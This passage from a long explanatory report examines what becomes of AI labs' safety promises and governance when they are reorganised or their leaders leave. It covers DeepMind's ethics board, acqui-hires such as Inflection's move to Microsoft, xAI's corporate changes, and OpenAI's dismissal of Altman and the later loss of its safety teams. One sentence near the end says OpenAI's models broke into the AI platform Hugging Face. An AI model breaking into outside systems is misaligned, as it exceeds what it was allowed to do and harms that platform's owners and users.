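The published messages support the engineers on formal authority. Gemini used to be run by a founder in London with a chief executive's title, and is now run by a Google senior vice president in California. It is harder to tell how much practical power moved that day. *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases, and one of Nolan's engineers had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Hassabis may have given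 up a title when other people were already doing the daily work.

Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day, which a Google spokesperson called a coincidence. He and three colleagues were founding Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research. Dean said being outside a public company would let the team make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted much the same freedom. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power, so Dean is not entirely free of Alphabet's influence.

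### Did Google break its promise?

By any reasonable standard, Google's commitment did not survive. If Google promised only to set up an ethics board, it could say that it did so, since a board met in 2015. But that would be a poor defence, because DeepMind's founders wanted people outside Google's control to have a say in what happened to powerful AI, and by 2021 they had a council of mostly Google executives. Nobody has publicly given a reason for the change that relates to the danger, such as evidence that AI was safer than the founders had feared.

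It is harder to say that Google breached a contract, because no outsider can check the terms of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, and the part about AGI may never have come into force. The founders were the obvious people to enforce it, but they had become Google employees running a lab that depended on Google's money, so they had strong reasons to keep negotiating rather than go to court. The public, whom the board was supposed to protect, had no contract to enforce.

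The public version of the promise was also largely too vague to break. Google never said how many members the board would have, how often it would meet or whether it could stop anything, so nobody could say when it had broken its word. If the anonymous account of the agreement is right, the founders did get specific terms in private, but outsiders couldn't hold Google to terms they had never seen.

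The condition on military work that Hassabis described to Levy was clear. Google dropped its public pledge against building AI for weapons in 2025, and in April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. That deal is very difficult to reconcile with the condition. The parties may have released Google from the condition before then, or decided that it didn't cover the merged unit. If so, neither Google nor Hassabis has explained this to the people who had relied on it.

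### Influence from the inside

A more favourable reading is that the founders lost the board but gained something better, because from 2023 Hassabis ran nearly all of Google's work on advanced AI. By August 2026 the Gemini app alone had more than 950 million monthly users. The nine-member board would have overseen a research lab, and Google could still have built a rival to it at Google Brain. A founder who leads the combined effort can shape the models themselves day to day.

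This would also have suited Hassabis's ambitions. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist but also identifies with Ender Wiggin, a science fiction character whose choices as a boy commander decide the fate of two species. Someone who hopes to play a pivotal part in history has good reason to prefer running the project to supervising it from a committee.

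The Pentagon deal tested this influence, and the evidence is discouraging. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind over the deal, described in *Why I left Google DeepMind* how he wrote 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight mechanisms. He suggested that Dean lead a new review body, and believed that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. Dean did not take up the proposal. Turner then wrote to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They had done nothing with the proposal by the time Google signed.

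This account comes from one participant, who had lost the argument. Hassabis may have objected in private, or may have thought the deal acceptable. But in 2018 he, Dean and DeepMind had all signed a public pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. If people that senior had used their influence to get firm limits into the contract, there should be some visible sign of it. Instead, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and in May a group of DeepMind's London staff began a campaign for union recognition, hoping to regain some leverage. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

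This kind of influence also lasts only as long as the job. A board with its own legal powers could have kept meeting after August 2026, whoever was running Gemini. Hassabis can still advise Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, but they are free to ignore his advice. For three years his position probably gave him more influence over Google's AI than a board seat would have. But the main reason for wanting a board was to give the public something that would remain after he moved on, and his position did not do that.

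Hassabis still sees a need for outside review, but now looks for it beyond Google. In 2026 he proposed a standards body for the whole industry. At first, leading labs would voluntarily submit their models to it for up to 30 days before release. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on the plan, compares the body to FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and argues that it would need a government regulator behind it, as FINRA has. The commentary argues that the plan is far better than nothing but too mild for the dangers Hassabis describes.

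An industry-wide body would avoid one weakness of the DeepMind board, because no single owner could dissolve it in a reorganisation. Rivals who took part would also all accept the same delay. But in one respect Hassabis is asking for less than he reportedly obtained in 2014. The standards body would review models that a company intends to release, whereas the board was to control AGI from the moment DeepMind built it, even if Google never meant to let anyone else use it.

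## What happens to a lab's promises when another company absorbs it or hires its leaders?

Google got DeepMind's researchers by buying the company, so the founders could make an ethics board a condition of the sale. Ten years later, Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of Inflection, a start-up run by one of those founders, Mustafa Suleyman, but did not buy the company. Inflection had made several public promises about safety, and these continued to apply only to Inflection.

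### How an acqui-hire works

The buyer of a company gets its contracts, debts and lawsuits along with its staff. In an acqui-hire, the larger company instead makes separate agreements with the people it wants and with the start-up they are leaving, often without a formal merger review, according to *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz.

A company that hires a start-up's leaders usually also licenses its technology, so the new employees can keep using what they built without the start-up suing for theft of its intellectual property. The licence fee also helps the start-up pay its investors, who might otherwise lose most of their investment. The start-up keeps its name, its products and its ownership of the technology, but often loses the people who could improve it.

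American law requires companies to notify the authorities of mergers above a certain size. Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) puts the threshold at $133.9 million for 2026. The rule covers purchases of shares and assets, not job offers, and the authorities generally count a licence as a purchase only if it is exclusive. A company can therefore spend billions of dollars on a non-exclusive licence and a few dozen job offers, and argue that it had nothing to report.

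### Inflection's move to Microsoft

Inflection, founded in March 2022, made a free chatbot called Pi, designed to be a companion as well as a source of information. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and lent it money. On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that Inflection's co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan would become chief executive and chief scientist of Microsoft AI.

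The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain, investigated. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) sets out five parts to the deal:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost the whole team accepted.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property.
- It paid for a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claim against Microsoft for hiring the staff.
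- It increased Inflection's line of credit and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use it.
- It agreed to lend back some of the people it had just hired, because the new staff at Inflection needed their help.

The CMA removed the sums from its published decision. American Action Forum, a policy institute in Washington, puts the licence at $620 million and the waiver at $30 million, and says that 70 employees moved to Microsoft. Inflection used the money to pay its investors, so Microsoft had paid the people who might have sued it. The public had been promised safety tests but had no legal claim that anyone needed to settle.

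Microsoft told the CMA that it had only hired individuals on the open labour market, that the deal did not depend on how many accepted its job offers, that some had gone elsewhere, and that Inflection still owned its products. The CMA disagreed, because British law defines an enterprise by its activities rather than by the legal entity that carries them out. AI products go out of date quickly, so the team that develops them is the core of the business. Microsoft had acquired a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", which the CMA concluded was a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and rivals did not see it as a threat.

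### Who owed Inflection's promises?

Inflection was one of the first seven companies to make the White House commitments, in July 2023. It published its own policy that October. Three days later, *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, listed it among the companies that saw a need to work with governments.

Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) was fairly specific. The company promised not to launch any model that failed its internal evaluations. It described a dedicated safety team, "not beholden to a product or technical team", that could delay a launch or scrap a feature. Outside experts, including mental health professionals, would try to make its models misbehave. Inflection also planned to publish safety documentation with each new model and, by the end of the year, to widen access to its bug bounty programme, which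 invites outsiders to look for flaws.

Inflection still had to keep all of these promises after the deal, because it had made them and still existed. But most of the people who would have staffed its safety and product teams now worked for Microsoft, and an independent safety team is of little use without a product team whose decisions it can overrule. Sean White, who replaced Suleyman, turned the company towards selling AI to businesses. In August 2024, Inflection began to limit how much free users could talk to Pi.

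The new Inflection had even less to do under the White House commitments. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model released by then. A later version covered models more powerful than the best one the signatory had already produced. A company that stops building more powerful models can therefore comply with either version without taking any action.

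The same study shows how hard it is to tell from outside that a safety team has gone. It scored companies on what they had published by the end of 2024, nine months after the deal, and gave Inflection 36.7%. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, because they checked safety before launch and authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. That explanation closely matches the wording of Inflection's October 2023 policy, so Inflection seems to have earned the credit for a team description it wrote before most of its staff left.

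There were other signs that nobody was looking after Inflection's promises. When MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories in 2024 how they had carried out their commitments, only Inflection did not respond. Yet in May 2024, two months after losing its leaders, the company had signed a new set of commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists it among sixteen organisations that agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, and Inflection is not among them.

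Microsoft had made the White House commitments on the same day as Inflection, so Suleyman's team went to a company that had publicly promised much the same things. That limited the loss to Inflection's own policy, which had no successor. The most valuable part of that policy was the safety team's independence. Microsoft may have given its safety staff similar powers, but it has never publicly said that it took over Inflection's policy.

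### Other labs that lost their leaders

Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have since made similar deals. ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff* calls Amazon's deal with Adept, a start-up that was building AI agents, a "similar maneuver". The prices in the table come from press reports because the companies seldom publish them.

| Deal | Date | Price | Who moved | Licence | Safety promises |
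|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Two co-founders and about 70 staff | Non-exclusive | Stayed with Inflection, which changed its business |
| Adept and Amazon | June 2024 | About $330 million | Founders and about two-thirds of staff | Models and datasets | Had not joined the White House or Seoul commitments |
| Character.AI and Google | August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 staff | Non-exclusive | Had joined neither; later tightened its rules for teenagers |
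| Scale AI and Meta | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Chief executive and a small group of staff | None; Meta bought 49% of the company | White House commitments stayed with Scale |
| Windsurf and Google | July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Two co-founders and about 40 staff | Non-exclusive | Had joined neither |
| Groq and Nvidia | December 2025 | $17 billion | Founder and several executives | Non-exclusive | Had joined neither; makes chips, not models |

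Rivals have also hired leaders away from Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two labs started by former OpenAI executives, without buying a licence.

Most of these start-ups had made few public safety promises. Inflection and Scale are the only two in the table that had made the White House commitments, and Scale mainly prepares training data and tests for other companies' models. Some of Scale's work was testing models for safety, and it is less convincing as a neutral judge of Meta's rivals now that Meta owns nearly half of it.

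A company can become more careful after its leaders leave. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and families sued it over the deaths of teenagers who had used it. In November 2025, more than a year after its founders had returned to Google, it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Lawsuits and public anger are a more likely explanation than the change of leaders, but the people who remained were still able to impose the restriction.

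The families also sued Google and the two founders personally. In May 2025 a judge in the first of these cases allowed claims against Google to proceed, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. The founders had changed employer, but families who said the product had harmed their children could still sue them. Those families had suffered an injury they could take to court, whereas someone who had only relied on a promise to test future models would have had much weaker grounds for a lawsuit.

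### Competition authorities take an interest

American officials have been suspicious of these deals since at least 2021, when Rohit Chopra, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned that technology companies might be designing deals to avoid notification (WilmerHale, *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*, 2026). In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine AI acqui-hires. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, said it could investigate a deal even if the companies had not filed for review. Three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), urged the FTC and the Justice Department to act, citing Windsurf and Groq. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared to be designed solely to avoid reporting requirements (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*,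 2026).

The Groq deal is the largest of these licence-and-hire arrangements and has led to the most serious investigation. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times account that the Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the December announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to unwind the deal. Nvidia said the deal was good for innovation and consumers. Groq still operates independently, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*.

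Stricter merger review would do little to protect safety promises directly, because competition authorities assess whether a deal will leave customers worse off. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal because so few people used Pi, Inflection's chatbot. A deal involving a small, cautious lab with few customers will usually pass that test, and reviewers don't have to find out what happened to the safety team.

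If large companies could no longer avoid review by hiring a start-up's engineers without buying the company, some would buy it. That could be a useful side effect, because they would then have to take on its contracts too.

### Musk stayed while xAI changed around him

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has remained under the control of its founder, Elon Musk. He formed the company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to a filing history from the Nevada Secretary of State (2023). Two weeks later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

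Musk made xAI a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC. The Decoder reported that xAI's stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment, and that state law required a public report each year with an outside assessment. xAI gave up this status in May 2024. CNBC found the change in state records the following year, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Meanwhile, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission.

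Hardly anyone noticed when xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) still described it as one a year later, and so did Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* that October. If journalists who follow the industry could miss the change for so long, the status can't have put much pressure on the company.

In the same month that it dropped this legal commitment, xAI made a voluntary one in Seoul, to publish a safety framework. The framework's history then ran alongside the company's:

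| Date | Change at the company | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Gives up public benefit status | Promises to publish one |
| February 2025 | None | Publishes a draft for future models and promises a final version within three months |
| 28 March 2025 | Acquires X, Musk's social network | Still a draft |
| August 2025 | Co-founder Igor Babuschkin leaves | Publishes the final version, about three months late |
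| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI | In force, and now a legal requirement under SB 53 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX lists on the stock market | The legal requirement continues |

The merger dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In July 2025, during the delay between the draft and final framework, xAI released Grok 4, its most powerful model up to that time, without a safety report.

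xAI still received some of the worst grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) after publishing the final version, Kulp (2025) reported that December in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. Anthropic came first in every category. Most companies' frameworks give outsiders little to hold them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve and found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. The median score was about 18%.

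SpaceX's purchase of xAI valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that xAI had billions of dollars of debt and was under regulatory scrutiny because Grok had spread sexualised images. SpaceX's accounts treat this merger and xAI's earlier merger with X as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled both sides. He kept control when SpaceX sold shares to the public. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board. This gives the founder the power that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has at Anthropic.

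Musk started xAI with eleven others, and press reports in late March 2026 said that the last of them had left. Babuschkin left to set up an investment firm that would support AI safety research, among other things. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures about a week after the SpaceX merger, bringing the number gone to six. The founders' reasons varied, and there is little public evidence that disputes over safety drove most of them out. Still, Musk is now the only founder left for anyone at xAI to appeal to if they think a plan departs from the company's original intentions.

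The mergers did strengthen one commitment. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it counts affiliated companies' revenue toward the size threshold. With X and then SpaceX in the same group, xAI would struggle to claim that it was too small to be covered. The stock market listing also brought more disclosure. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes frank warnings to investors about Grok's legal and regulatory problems. SpaceX must give these warnings to protect shareholders, but the public can read them too.

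### Buying the company or hiring its people

Windsurf, which makes software for programmers, went through both kinds of deal in July 2025. On 11 July Google hired its chief executive and other senior staff and took a licence to Windsurf's technology. Three days later Cognition, a rival start-up, agreed to buy the rest of the company. Windsurf's customer contracts went to Cognition, while the leaders who had been in charge when they were signed went to Google. If Windsurf had promised in a contract to let outsiders test its models, Cognition, not Google, would have taken on that promise.

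SpaceX is in the same position as Cognition because it bought xAI along with its debts, its legal disputes over Grok and its safety framework. A buyer can still rewrite a voluntary policy the next day, and how far courts will hold a new owner to an old promise is a separate legal question. But outsiders at least know which company to ask about the promise. After an acqui-hire, the original lab may no longer be able to keep its promise, and the company that hired its leaders could keep it but never made that commitment.

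Defenders of these deals can reply that safety depends more on people than on documents. If Inflection's staff were careful there, they may be just as careful at Microsoft, with more money and many more users to protect. The CMA found that the team brought its priorities and ways of working to Microsoft, which gives this argument some support, though the CMA was looking at product development, not safety. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a Microsoft team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays within limits and under human control. Microsoft might well not have adopted that goal without him.

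The hiring companies also have higher White House scores. Google scored 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon and Meta 66.7% and Nvidia 50%, while Inflection and Scale each scored 36.7%. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, Microsoft scored 66.7% and Inflection zero. But large companies have more staff to write the documents that earn these points, and they did not need the new arrangements to start writing them. The scores suggest that the hired staff joined companies with better-documented safety practices, but they are not evidence that the staff improved those practices. Inflection earned a point for an empowered safety team and Microsoft did not, so if the hired staff brought that practice with them, Microsoft's publications did not show it.

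Leaders can also bring less caution with them. Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and later complained that large companies worried too much about their brands to launch anything fun. Google then paid billions of dollars in a deal that brought him back, and made him one of Gemini's technical leaders. At Meta, Scale's former chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took charge of AI development in mid-2025, and Meta still got one of the worst grades in that December's safety index. Six months is a short time to change a company that size, but there was no sign yet that hiring him had improved safety.

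A new employer can overrule or dismiss even careful leaders, as Google could with DeepMind's founders. The leaders are in the best position to ask for firmer safety commitments before they sign. Inflection's leaders could have made the licence conditional on Microsoft adopting their October 2023 policy, including the safety team's right to delay a launch. The CMA redacted much of the agreement in its published decision, so such a term may exist, but neither company has mentioned one.

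## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive?

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Microsoft then offered to hire OpenAI's staff, much as it hired Inflection's four months later. Five days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

### The board's power on paper

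In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit board moved the staff and the business into a for-profit subsidiary so it could accept $1 billion from Microsoft. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, the directors had no duty to investors, only to the mission of building AGI that was safe and benefited everyone. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary but had no seat on the board.

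The board had six members, so four could dismiss anyone, including the other two. Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one after several directors left.

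### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Altman by video call at noon on Friday. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company. They said publicly that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

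By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

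OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would collapse without Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them that their duty could not be to let it fail. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible under OpenAI's rules, but it is unlikely to have reassured employees.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the "only path to advance and defend the mission". Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join the two men at Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal,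 also signed.

The board gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman on Wednesday 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two experienced business and government figures, joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer, and Altman returned to the board the following March.

*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged in testimony that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. He had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". The outgoing board did technically appoint the new one, as Taylor said, but an investor with no votes had helped choose directors who were supposed to be independent of investors.

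### What the directors say on oath

Much of this detail became public through *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, but by then the jury had heard from most of the people involved.

Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The nonprofit's control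 depended on that trust, since outside directors mostly knew only what management chose to tell them.

The board's evidence was weaker than its conclusions. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to them by disappearing email and kept it from Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Nearly all the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. One section concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed approval from the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed risky releases. Sutskever admitted under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. He had not asked Kwon, whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, because it had not occurred to him.

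Murati's testimony supports part of this account. Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that she said Altman was untruthful about whether a new model needed the board's review. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

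Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). He called the dismissal an incredible betrayal and said that he could have had a much easier life at Microsoft, but that he came back because he cared about the mission and the people. He has a fair complaint about the process, because Toner confirmed that the directors had not let him or Brockman give their side before the vote (Lopatto, 2026).

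OpenAI's new board had a law firm, WilmerHale, review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company reported the firm's conclusion that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The testimony of the directors who dismissed him is compatible with most of this, since they did not say that a particular product was about to cause a disaster. But directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them also can't tell whether his products are safe, so the breakdown of trust was itself a safety problem.

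### Why the legal power was not enough

The directors reversed the dismissal themselves, without a court overturning it, because about nine in ten employees were threatening to leave. Sutskever had not expected staff to "feel strongly either way", even though he worked with them every day. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the board of any lab there could face the same threat. The threat will be weaker if the staff know the directors and have some reason to trust them. Sutskever remembered seeing McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, at the office about as often as there were board meetings.

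Microsoft could hire all seven hundred OpenAI employees, who would normally have struggled to find new jobs together. It also had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He said he had wanted to prevent a mass departure that would hurt both companies.

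Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made the staff's threats to leave much more credible and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. The board's duty to the mission had become a reason to back down. If the directors had held firm, they would have kept full control of a nearly empty company, while much the same people might have carried on the same research at Microsoft, where nobody responsible for protecting the mission could stop them.

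Other labs' boards would face a similar problem, because rivals will pay enormous sums for a good team. Few would face it as severely, with one partner holding the computers, the licence and the money. A lab could reduce the risk by getting its partners to agree not to recruit its staff during a dispute over control, though competition law limits such agreements.

The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Thrive campaigned for Altman's return. Nobody can tell from the letter how many people signed it for money, out of loyalty or because their colleagues had. The timing of the sale was unlucky, but any lab that pays its staff in shares gives them a reason to oppose a board that puts the share price at risk, and at a listed company they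 can see the price fall within minutes.

The board's fourth difficulty, and the easiest to avoid, was its failure to explain itself. Nadella said he couldn't get clear answers from the directors and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Staff didn't know that many of the complaints had come from Murati, the executive then leading the effort to bring Altman back. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors had made her interim chief executive without making sure she would defend their decision.

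### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then.

The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it did not cover computers that OpenAI acquired later. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall from 20% to 2%. OpenAI could also have given the team most of its share near the end of the four years, so it would have been hard to show early on that the company had broken the promise.

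The team lasted ten months. Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May 2024 and Leike resigned within a day. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. People familiar with the team's work told Fortune that month that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

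OpenAI said it was dissolving the team to integrate safety work more deeply into its research. Safety researchers may well do better work alongside the people building the models, but that doesn't explain why the team was short of computing power before it was dissolved. Afterwards, safety work had no separate budget that anyone could compare with what OpenAI had promised.

The board's failed dismissal of Altman probably made the Superalignment team's position worse, since Sutskever lost his board seat and much of his standing in the company. But ChatGPT's growth had left every group at OpenAI competing for the same chips, so management would have been tempted to underfund the team even if the board had not tried to remove Altman.

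### Departures and reorganised teams

OpenAI has since broken up or reorganised several other safety teams.

| Team | Its work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing OpenAI and the world for AGI | Dissolved it in October 2024 |
| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks | Reassigned its leader in July 2024; hired a new head from Anthropic in February 2026 |
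| Mission Alignment | Promoting the mission inside and outside the company | Created it in September 2024; disbanded it in February 2026 |

Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI Readiness team, testified that OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs there. She left because she saw none that would let her continue her work. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve "without that kind of work being done", and worried that the directors appointed after the crisis had less safety experience than those they replaced.

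Many senior people left too. Leike went to Anthropic. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over much of the alignment research, followed him in August 2024. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, left that October, and Lilian Weng, vice president for safety, left in November. In July 2026 the head of safety systems announced that he was leaving, days before OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain.

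A list of closed teams can exaggerate the decline, because some of their work continued elsewhere in OpenAI under other names. The company still employs safety researchers and tests its models before release. The turnover matters mainly because it removed people senior enough to object, and because nobody outside OpenAI can easily check whether the reorganised groups have resources comparable to those of the closed teams.

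### Did trying to enforce safety make it weaker?

Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that the directors believed Altman could not be trusted to run a safe OpenAI. But Altman stayed while the directors and leading safety-minded researchers left, so Fried said "it seems like overall safety has been harmed".

The board probably had less power over Sam Altman in the first few months after he returned as chief executive. It had lost its most sceptical members and had publicly failed to keep him out. Altman said on a podcast in 2024 that the board's legal power to fire him hadn't quite worked "in practice", which he called a kind of governance failure.

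The longer-term case is weaker. Fried and Reiter count Murati and Sutskever among the departing staff who seemed most safety-minded. But Murati testified that her concerns about Altman were "completely management related", and Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company. Some of the others took their skills to Anthropic, so their leaving OpenAI was not entirely bad for safety.

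Fried also compares OpenAI after the crisis with OpenAI before it. The fairer comparison is with what would have happened if the board had done nothing, because the board might have lost its independence anyway. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. If an ally of Altman had then taken her seat, the board would have been split three to three, with no majority to remove Altman.

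Plenty of evidence supports the view that the removal failed because the board handled it badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. His memo suggested several people the directors might question, but he recalled no discussion of questioning them. The directors could have checked the main allegations, secured a successor who agreed with the board, and given staff a few documented examples on the first day. These steps would surely have improved their chances.

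Doing all this in secret would have been hard, however. Each additional witness might have warned Altman, and the directors needed every vote they had. A fuller explanation might not have won over the staff either. Murati knew the complaints better than almost anyone, having supplied many of them, and she still wanted Altman to stay. A well-run dismissal might have kept him out, but a large part of the company would probably have gone to Microsoft.

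The directors could have done something less drastic, such as putting Altman on leave while an outside firm investigated, or insisting on seeing the safety review for each new model before its release. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee has said that its later requests for delays met no pushback. Delaying a release would have left Altman in his job and given staff much less reason to walk out. But it would not have solved the directors' main problem, because they would still have had to rely on Altman's company to tell them which releases to delay.

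## What did OpenAI's restructuring keep, and is it being honoured?

After Altman's return in November 2023, a nonprofit still had full legal control of OpenAI. A year later the company proposed to end that control. Two state attorneys general pressed it to reconsider, and in October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit with less power than before, but more than management had first planned.

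### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

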